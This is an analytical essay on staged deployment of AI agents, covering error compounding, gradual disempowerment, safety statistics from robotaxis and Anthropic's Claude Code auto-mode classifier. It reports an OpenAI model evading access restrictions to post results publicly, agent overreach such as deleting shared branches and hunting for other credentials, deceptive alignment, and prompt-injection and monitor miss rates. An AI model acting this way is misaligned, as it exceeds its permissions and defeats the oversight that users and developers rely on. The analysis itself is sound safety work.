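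People also cannot count on one institution to correct another. If wages disappear, for example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would create a political problem, because citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on their taxes.

Step-by-step checks would miss this process because no single step has to involve a failure. A company that replaces its purchasing staff with agents would check whether orders arrive on time and cost less, and both might be true. Kulveit and colleagues expect the early stages to look prosperous, with strong growth and efficient public services. AI systems might keep doing what each user asks while people's overall influence declined. That decline would come from thousands of decisions like the purchasing company's, and no company is responsible for measuring their combined effect.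 The process would also become harder to reverse over time, because the people who wanted to reverse it would have less money and political leverage, and fewer of them would still know how to do the work.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as non-linear, because small disruptions weaken society's resilience until a critical event brings catastrophe. In the version by Kulveit and colleagues, no such event is necessary. Both are scenarios that other researchers dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar accounts, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long interruption would give people time to notice what they had lost and change course. The scenario also concerns whole societies over many years, so a good or bad result from one company's agent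 is weak evidence for or against it.

### Better models and better supervision

Models are making fewer mistakes, which could offset much of this. METR found in 2025 that the length of tasks that agents could complete with 80% success had doubled about every 204 days, almost the same pace as at 50% success. METR also read records of failed attempts and found that a newer model adapted to its mistakes much better than an older one, which tended to repeat what had not worked. Such improvement would lower n as well as the number of initial errors.

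A lower failure rate per action reduces total risk only if firms do not offset it by letting agents take more actions or riskier ones. If the failure rate per action falls to a tenth while agents take ten times as many actions, the expected number of failures stays the same. If some of the new actions are irreversible, expected harm may still rise.

People's errors compound too, so agents should be compared with employees doing the same job. Fergus Hamilton, whose 2026 analysis Zhao discusses, fitted success curves for people and AI models. His curves imply that people succeed about 20% of the time on tasks ten times as long as those they complete half the time. The equivalent rate for the leading models of that time is between 0.4% and 6%. People therefore seemed to do better than the models as tasks got longer, but Zhao's objection applies here too, because the curves compare different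 tasks and do not show how errors build up within one.

Supervision could help most where failures cause further failures. If a reviewer catches errors before the agent builds on them, n falls, and lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the average cluster. Because cluster size is so sensitive to n in this range, even a slight tightening of supervision is valuable, and a slight loosening is dangerous. Yan and colleagues assume that supervision lowers n and do not measure the effect, but they cite related experiments. Olausson and colleagues found that outside feedback, including feedback from people, helped models repair code. Huang and colleagues found that models did not reason more accurately when they reviewed their own answers without outside help.

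A firm may not pay for enough supervision. Yan and colleagues trained a program to decide, in a simulated project, when a human should take control from an AI agent and when to hand it back. When one error strongly raised the risk of others, the program kept the human in charge 74% of the time, compared with 1% when the effect was a third as strong. But when the fixed cost of human control rose by 25% from its middle setting, the human's share of the time fell from 46% to 14%, and the chance of at least three incidents in quick succession rose from 46% to 57%. The simulation used invented costs and a supervisor who sees every incident immediately, but it illustrates how competition could increase risk by making human time seem too expensive, even if supervision works.

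### When more autonomy cannot harm the human

There is also a mathematical case for letting agents stop asking humans before they act. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model an agent that chooses at each step between acting alone and asking, while a human chooses between trusting and overseeing. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can substitute another action or shut the agent down. Otherwise the agent's proposed action goes ahead, even if the agent acts alone while the human has chosen to oversee.

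The theorem has two conditions. The first is that the game is a "Markov potential game", in which the long-run values for the two players have a part in common:

Agent's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's behaviour

Human's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's behaviour

The other condition, called "ask-burden", is that the human's separate term does not fall when the agent acts instead of asking, meaning the human gets no extra benefit simply from being asked.

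Suppose the agent stops asking in one situation and is better off as a result. The human's behaviour has not changed, so the agent's separate term is the same and the whole gain must come from Φ. The human shares that gain and, by the ask-burden condition, loses nothing elsewhere, so the human cannot be worse off. The same reasoning applies to each later step, so under these conditions a long series of steps from asking to acting alone never harms the human, as long as each one benefits the agent.

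Defenders of gradual deployment would want this kind of guarantee, but it follows mostly from the conditions. The simplest way to meet them is to give both players identical rewards, which makes anything good for the agent good for the human by definition. Overman and Bayati present the conditions as requirements for designers and do not claim that existing agents meet them. They also calculate that if each player's reward differs from a shared reward by up to κ per step, a change that benefits the agent can reduce the human's total discounted reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each future step relative to the one before. At γ = 0.99 that is 400κ, so the bound allows a large loss even when the conflict of interest at each step is small.

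A commercial deployment also affects parties that this game leaves out. The firm profits from removing the approval step, and a stranger may be harmed if the agent leaks medical records. The theorem also assumes that the human's behaviour doesn't change, while Mitchell and colleagues expect people to become less careful after a good record.

Overman and Bayati tested the idea by training two language models, one as the agent and one in the human's role, on 114 scenarios involving tools such as email and payments. On 30 new scenarios, the agent asked 99.4% of the time at risky points and only 3.9% of the time at safe ones. Agents can learn to ask selectively, which would save human attention for the decisions that need it. However, the training rewards already reflected which points were risky, and a firm granting a new permission often does not yet know where the risks are.

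### What anyone has measured

The evidence is strongest for permissions that are riskier in combination, because researchers have demonstrated data theft that requires an agent to have all three parts of the trifecta. Tests also show that human reviewers miss dangerous actions, although the point at which an agent acts faster than its supervisors can check will vary by job. Some evidence suggests that failures cluster, but estimates of n and how it depends on permissions come only from models. Agents do take irreversible actions, but we lack a record of how much harm these cause when they go wrong. Gradual disempowerment is so far an argument about the future.

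None of this work measures how expected harm changes as a single agent gains one permission after another, so the overall pattern is unknown. A firm can still foresee some of the large increases in risk. One is likely when a new permission combines dangerously with those the agent already has, takes the agent's work beyond what reviewers can check, or allows something irreversible for the first time. Good results from before such a permission is granted are weak evidence about what will happen afterwards.

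## What a stage of deployment can prove: the robotaxi record

Defenders of gradual deployment accept that nobody can foresee every jump in risk, and they see this as a reason to deploy systems early and on a small scale. OpenAI made an influential version of this argument in its March 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment*. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to arrive in a single leap. A developer who expects a leap can only practise for it by treating today's systems with exaggerated caution, so OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Releasing models in steps should show how people misuse them and give society time to adapt.

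OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, raised the stronger objection that the post tilted OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Because evidence about a new system is nearly always incomplete, requiring critics to show that a step is dangerous favours going ahead, whereas requiring the developer to show that it is safe favours waiting.

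OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example of gradual deployment. OpenAI had given staff limited, monitored use of a new model that could work on a problem for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, and in one case it got around restrictions on its outside access and posted its results on a public website for code. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. This is close to what defenders of gradual deployment promise, since the harm was small and OpenAI learned something it could not have learned from its earlier tests. But OpenAI could not take back the posted results by pausing access, and other people had already used them in their own work.

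The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rebuild their work around it. Safety slows the process further where mistakes can do serious harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to go through a similar cycle of practice and improvement, because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last. Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because someone wanted them quickly would fail long before it controlled anything important.

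They do not want people to have to approve every action, because they expect that people would start approving without checking, or that a less safe competitor would win out. They prefer ordinary safety engineering, such as automatic cut-offs, minimal access, reversible actions and monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong. Some surprises will still get through, so they make resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected developments, the main aim of policy. They also regard races in which companies sacrifice safety as an old problem that regulation can solve, and self-driving cars are one of their main examples.

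### What a clean record can show

A stage without accidents proves more when it includes more actions. If an agent has the same chance p of a serious failure each time it acts, the chance of n actions without one is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the highest p consistent with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, the answer is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Drug safety specialists apply this result, called the rule of three, to side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses that their absence does not mean the drug is free of them.

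Suppose a company lets an agent issue 3,000 refunds and none goes to the wrong person. The true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If the company then lets the agent issue 3 million refunds, about 3,000 could go to the wrong person.

A larger trial would not help if the next stage grew in proportion. After n actions without a failure, the upper bound on the expected number of failures in the next m actions is 3m/n. This bound is 3,000 if the next stage is a thousand times larger than the trial, 3 if the two are the same size, and 0.3 if the next stage is a tenth as large. A clean record therefore supports a modest expansion much better than a huge one.

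The true failure rate may be far below the bound, and a company usually knows more about its product than its record of use shows. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, finds that strong evidence of safety gathered before road testing can help substantially. For example, suppose careful design justifies 90% confidence that the refund agent has no serious fault, leaving a 10% chance of a fault that misdirects one refund in 1,000. After 3,000 clean refunds, that chance falls to about 0.5%. A small stage can therefore rule out common faults, but it provides almost no evidence about rare ones. If the suspected fault misdirects only one refund in a million, the same record leaves the 10% almost unchanged, and a faulty agent would very probably fail at least once in the next 3 million refunds.

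*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini) turns this kind of reasoning into a method for expanding in steps. The operator starts small to contain the risk while confidence is low, then uses safe operation to justify a larger scale. The method predicts safe operation only for a limited period ahead, and the prediction improves as evidence accumulates (Salako and Muhammad, 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*). This is the best formal support for gradual deployment, but it does not justify arbitrarily large steps.

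Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove themselves. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The number of miles without a death that would show a rate no worse than this is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here C is the confidence level, 0.95, and R is the chance of completing a mile without a death, 0.9999999891. The answer is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

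Even that would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. To estimate the cars' death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. If the rate equals the human one, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would take even longer to measure because deaths would be rarer. Injuries are common enough that a few million miles without one would be informative.

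Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot prove safety before cars go on sale, and that developers need other evidence. Near misses are one source. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that where near misses are much more common than accidents, a developer who finds and corrects the causes of near misses can gain confidence faster than losses accumulate. It also argues that because a new technology is uncertain, developers must respond to every near miss rather than wait for deaths.

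### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions of the kind people would typically report to the police in its first million miles without a human driver. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without one, so the distance had doubled about every five months. Each doubling adds as many miles as the cars had driven before it, a far smaller step than the thousandfold jump in the refund example.

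The service area grew in steps too. Waymo began expanding south from San Francisco in August 2024 and reached San Jose in November 2025. Later that month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) extended the permitted area to the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Waymo gave no timetable for using all of it.

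Waymo calculates that its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The Waymo figures come from federally required crash reports and include crashes that were someone else's fault. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on the same types of road in the same areas.

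Waymo adjusts the injury figure for human drivers in two ways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, and it raises the figure because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. The second adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports this. Researchers examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removing duplicates and incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than people would have had, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The researchers had to judge which incidents were too minor, but a few wrong judgements would not remove a difference this large.

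This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on ordinary streets. That average includes drunk and tired drivers, so an alert and sober driver would be a higher standard. It is also still unclear whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes. Waymo has driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes that nobody dies. Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately because it considers the mileage too small for a statistical comparison.

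The number of crashes can also rise while the crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, while its crash rate per million miles was falling. If the taxis replace trips that people would otherwise have driven, the city should still have fewer accidents overall.

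The injury statistics reveal less about rare situations, because these can be dangerous but have almost no effect on an injury rate if nobody has yet been hurt. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had passed school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop signs. In May 2026, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

### A new kind of road

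Waymo's published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, where the company began carrying passengers without a driver in November 2025. CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area* reports that the service started with some riders in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different". One of the company's engineering directors added that crashes are more severe at higher speeds, and that roadworks and police activity can be different.

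Waymo's robotaxis had trouble with roadworks and police activity. After several cars drove into freeway construction zones in April and May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway rides, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars. In one case the police chased a taxi with a couple inside, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to freeways to July.

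The same problem recurred on November 5, when three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on California's freeways, calling it an "imminent hazard". The bar does not affect ordinary streets. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

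On November 25, Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reported a recall of about 4,500 cars after 11 had entered closed freeway lanes since the start of October. Three of those entries happened on November 9, three days after Waymo changed where its cars could drive in order to avoid such closures. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports two recalls in the days after California's freeway ban. The ban was still in force in late November and will remain until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

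Defenders of gradual deployment can point to the limited damage. Waymo says that the November construction-zone entries in California caused no collisions or injuries, and the DMV could withdraw access to one type of road without closing the whole service. But the long record on city streets had not shown that the cars could handle freeway closures, and the corrections after May did not solve the problem. The lack of injuries is also weak evidence, because even if all 11 entries were harmless, that would be compatible with a chance of up to 24% that the next one would hurt someone.

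### Cruise and Tesla

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its permits after a single crash. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it believed the company had withheld information about the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted that it had given federal regulators a false report.

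Narayanan and Kapoor think Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. They also point to Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety helped companies succeed commercially in this industry. Four companies are too few to establish that, since they also differed in funding and technology. But the Cruise case does show that carelessness can be very expensive when a regulator controls access to the road, and that a regulator cannot learn from a failure if the company hides part of it.

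Tesla, the fourth company in their comparison, instead sold driver-assistance software to ordinary customers, who had to supervise it, before moving towards driverless cars. Supervised driving can produce many miles, but the accident record leaves out mistakes that the driver corrected in time. IIHS adds that monotonous supervision tires people and that many drivers trust such systems too much. According to the Los Angeles Times, federal regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin. Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a comparable crash rate for Tesla. Supervision leaves the same gap in the record when a firm cites the good record of an agent whose users approved each action as evidence that the agent no longer needs approval.

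### When people get used to warnings

A run of good luck can also change how people interpret warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets. The shuttles had returned safely each time, and engineers and managers gradually accepted the damage as normal. Vaughan called this "normalization of deviance". The programme had completed 24 flights before the disaster, a record compatible with up to a 12% chance of losing the shuttle on any one flight.

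*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies the idea to AI agents. Rehberger argues that language models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker is involved, yet companies increasingly let their output trigger consequential actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, so companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security, and over time they relax or skip human oversight because "it worked last time".

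This is an argument by analogy, and a company can have good reasons to reduce oversight, such as a better model or a new safeguard. But it still needs evidence about the particular failure that the oversight was there to catch. Attacks make that evidence harder to judge, because the rule of three assumes a constant failure rate and attacks can change the rate. An agent may have a perfect record only because no one has seriously tried to attack it, and a new permission may give attackers a reason to start.

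Waymo's entries into construction zones could have come to seem normal in the same way, since each harmless one makes the next less alarming. The company called them "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV saw a recurring failure. An outside regulator has less to lose by treating a near miss as a warning, which is a good reason not to leave that judgement to the company alone.

### What software agents share with robotaxis

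Gradual deployment depends on people being able to see failures, survive the early ones, use them to anticipate later ones, and reverse a step before it is too late. Robotaxis meet most of these conditions unusually well.

Robotaxi crashes happen in public, and companies must report them. Software agents often fail out of sight, and someone whose data an agent has leaked may never find out. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar contrast between transport and social media, where researchers still disagree about which harms the recommendation algorithms cause. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. An agent that deletes a company's files is closer to transport, because the owner will notice, while one that gives thousands of people slightly bad advice is closer to social media.

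Even visible failures are hard to interpret without detailed records. IIHS warns that the federal data are too poor for continuous monitoring of a large robotaxi expansion. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor in a car that has made 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed hazards. If the log gives only the total of four failures, an assessor cannot tell how many were dangerous. They find that even cautious attempts to allow for the missing detail can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. An agent's log has the same weakness if it records both a needless question to the user and a deleted database simply as errors.

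A car can hit only what is near it, so most robotaxi failures are local. But the cars run the same software, so one fault can affect many of them at once, as when Waymo's taxis shut down during a power outage in San Francisco. Copies of an AI agent also share software, and they usually lack a car's physical limits. A faulty update can reach every customer on the same day, and one agent may have access to the records of thousands of people.

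Freeway driving exposed failures that millions of miles in the city had not, which is a warning that experience may not carry over to new conditions. A new tool can change an agent's work even more than a new type of road changes a car's. Agents also raise a problem that cars do not, which researchers call deceptive alignment: a system might behave well in tests and early use, then act harmfully once it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an engineering problem that developers can detect and correct, but they acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. If an agent behaves differently when observed, more observation of the same kind will not reveal the danger.

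Robotaxi companies also cannot expand overnight, because they have to build cars and obtain permits. A software company can give all its users a new permission in a single update, so the thousandfold jump from a small trial is a realistic possibility. It could still choose to expand in smaller steps, but it doesn't have to wait for vehicles to be built.

A robotaxi permit also lets a public regulator reverse a step. The DMV barred Waymo from freeways six days after the Burlingame incident, without having to prove that someone would die. Most software agents need no permit, so the developer or the customer usually decides whether to pull back, although some people propose licensing the models behind the agents. Developers and customers can act faster than a regulator, but an agent working overnight may take thousands of actions before anyone reads the first complaint.

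## Claude Code: from approving every command to automatic approval

Software agents have no equivalent of the public crash reports for robotaxis, so outsiders depend largely on what developers choose to publish. Anthropic has published a good deal about Claude Code. During 2026, the company stopped asking most users to approve the agent's commands and had a second AI model review them instead. It made the change in stages and tested whether the model or the user judged commands better.

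### The steps by date

When Anthropic launched Claude Code in 2025, it asked for approval before changing a file or running a command. Users could turn off almost all prompts and checks with an option called "dangerously-skip-permissions". They could also run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a command can do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sandbox as safe but laborious, because each new ability needs configuring and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presented auto mode as a middle way between constant prompts and none. Auto mode became the default on August 14, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*.

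| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| March 24 | Anthropic offers auto mode as a research preview on its Team plan |
| May 18–22 | Anthropic adds it to the Pro plan |
| June 1–5 | Anthropic lets customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft turn it on |
| July 10 | Anthropic makes it generally available |
| August 14 | Anthropic makes it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
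| September 28 | Anthropic makes it the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and cloud service |
| September 29 | Anthropic extends it to some automated runs, which have nobody to answer a prompt |
| October 16 | Anthropic reverses the September 29 change |
| Late October | Anthropic begins making it the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans |

Auto mode is a strong example for defenders of gradual deployment. Anthropic improved it during the almost five months between its release and its becoming the default on any subscription plan. *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) describes a June update that blocked destructive commands affecting a project's code history or its servers. Auto mode had more than 20 rules about what to block in March, and Anthropic's documentation now lists more than 40 kinds of blocked action. The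 company also reversed one of its steps after 17 days, but did not give a reason in its changelog.

Anthropic's advice to users loosened over the same period. In March, it recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. By August, it advised only that users review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business and its customers rely on.

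### What users did before auto mode

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy describes Claude Code when permission prompts were still the default. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in length over three months, but the median stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

Users also supervised differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, users did so over 40% of the time. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work Claude does between one stop and the next.

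Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. This is plausible, but the reasons people gave for interrupting were mostly not about danger. The most common was supplying missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The other leading reasons were that users already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. Experienced users' higher rate of interruption is therefore weak evidence that they catch harmful actions.

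Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, and those who never liked the agent may have left. Anthropic adds that the original settings favoured approving each action, so part of the trend may be people changing those settings to suit themselves.

The study's estimate that 0.8% of actions were irreversible is for agents that customers built, not for Claude Code. Anthropic could examine those actions only one at a time, so the estimate also misses harm from combinations such as the lethal trifecta. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests. All the data came from one developer's models in late 2025 and early 2026.

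Anthropic bases its case for a "deployment overhang" partly on its own employees' use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, which is far longer than Claude Code's longest runs. It warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's measures how long a person would need and Anthropic's measures how long the agent ran.

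These figures support the claim that models could finish more work alone. They provide less evidence about whether that would be safe, because an agent can complete a task and still delete something it shouldn't along the way.

### How auto mode decides

When a user asks Claude Code to fix a bug and publish the result, it first applies any rules the user has set, such as always allowing the project's tests or never allowing deletions. It can then read files and edit most files in the project folder without review, since programmers can usually restore earlier versions. Nearly everything else, including most commands and internet connections, goes to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action.

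The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material using step-by-step reasoning and may allow the action.

Anthropic limits what the classifier can read. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to win approval for an action. It also does not receive the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. A separate check scans that material before it reaches the agent.

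If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval.

Many of the dangers Anthropic had in mind were cases of overreach, in which the agent tries to help but does more than the user wanted. In one example from the company's internal records, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (outdated lines of development in a project), and it tried to delete branches from the shared server. In another, the agent could not log in to a service and, without asking, searched for other credentials, which might have been meant for a different task.

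Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| Stages used | Benign actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage trades some safety for convenience. It cuts needless blocks from 850 per 10,000 benign actions to 40, but it lets through about one overreaching action in six instead of one in fifteen. Even at that 0.4% rate, a third of sessions with 100 benign actions would have at least one needless block, so the agent carries on after a block instead of stopping.

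The test included only 52 cases of overreach, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. It also left out any overreach that nobody noticed, because the cases came from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

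Claude Code can also lose a user's prohibitions. If a user tells Claude not to publish anything yet, the classifier blocks attempts to publish. But the classifier gets that instruction from the conversation, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the instruction. This matters most in long sessions, which auto mode encourages. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to set a permanent rule.

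Two features of auto mode make Claude less likely to stop. In March, an automated run with no user to ask would end when it reached the limit on blocked actions. According to the current documentation, such a run now continues without the blocked action. Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's request relies on them. In the February study, Claude Code asked such questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and Anthropic called such stops an important form of oversight. The classifier can block a dangerous command, but it cannot replace these questions because it does not find out what the user wants.

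### People compared with the classifier

People who see many approval prompts tend to stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's announcement of the August change, users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts. Most commands are harmless, and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so the high rate alone does not prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work. People may judge better when the agent asks rarely and about something that matters to them, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command.

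Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do programming work with Claude Code. At one point in each session, the text of an approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though the command never ran.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Anthropic found elsewhere that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, so a regular user who approved everything by hand could easily pass 50 prompts in a day.

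Adding human review to auto mode would have helped very little. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped only six of the 116 that auto mode missed, or about 5%, which is below their average rate. Together they would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. A tired human reviewing what the classifier allows would therefore be a poor backup, at least for commands like these.

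The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command did damage. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. A programmer whose own database was at risk might read prompts more carefully, or might be in more of a hurry. Dangerous commands are presumably also much rarer than one per session in real work, which would give people even less reason to stay alert. The exact figures may not carry over to ordinary work, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that moderate errors in either direction would not close it. The commands in this test were also clearly dangerous, while the overreach in the March test was often ambiguous. The August announcement gives no newer result for that harder test.

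Anthropic's second comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded any harm in these sessions. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, and as unintended if the user had not explicitly asked for the action. Serious unintended harm appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

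This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users or their employers still chose whether to turn on auto mode at that time, so the two groups may have had different habits and tasks. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and the announcement does not give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, manual approval would be slightly safer, with serious harm in 0.63 sessions per 1,000 rather than 0.72.

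Also at Anthropic's request, outside firms tested how well auto mode resisted deliberate attacks. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real programming sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of these attacks, so memorising the examples cannot fully explain the improvement.

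The Trajectory Labs test, in which no prompt injection succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, also covered Codex, OpenAI's rival programming agent. Codex's Auto-review mode corresponds roughly to auto mode, and its Full Access mode to skipping approval prompts. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attacks succeeded in Auto-review mode and 19.03% in Full Access mode. These results are for July versions, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against the latest Claude models. Most of Claude's resistance in this test therefore came from the models themselves, so the test provides little evidence of how much the classifier adds. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts but sees the 11% of dangerous commands it missed as a reason for caution.

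### How much extra danger would cancel the gain

The experiment compares two reviewers judging the same number of dangerous commands. But auto mode also lets agents run longer and do more, which could produce more dangerous commands. People missed 910 commands, about 7.8 times as many as the 116 that auto mode missed. If agents in auto mode attempted about eight times as many dangerous commands as they would with manual approval, about the same number would get through.

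The ratio depends on how careful the human reviewer was. This table keeps auto mode's miss rate at 11%.

| Human reviewer | Dangerous commands caught | Increase in attempts that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because prompts are off | 0% | 9.1 times |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 8.6 times |
| All testers | 13.6% | 7.8 times |
| A fairly careful reviewer | 50% | 4.5 times |
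| A very careful reviewer | 89% | None needed |

If auto mode's miss rate were 17%, as it was for the overreaching actions in March, the figure for all testers would fall to about 5.1 times.

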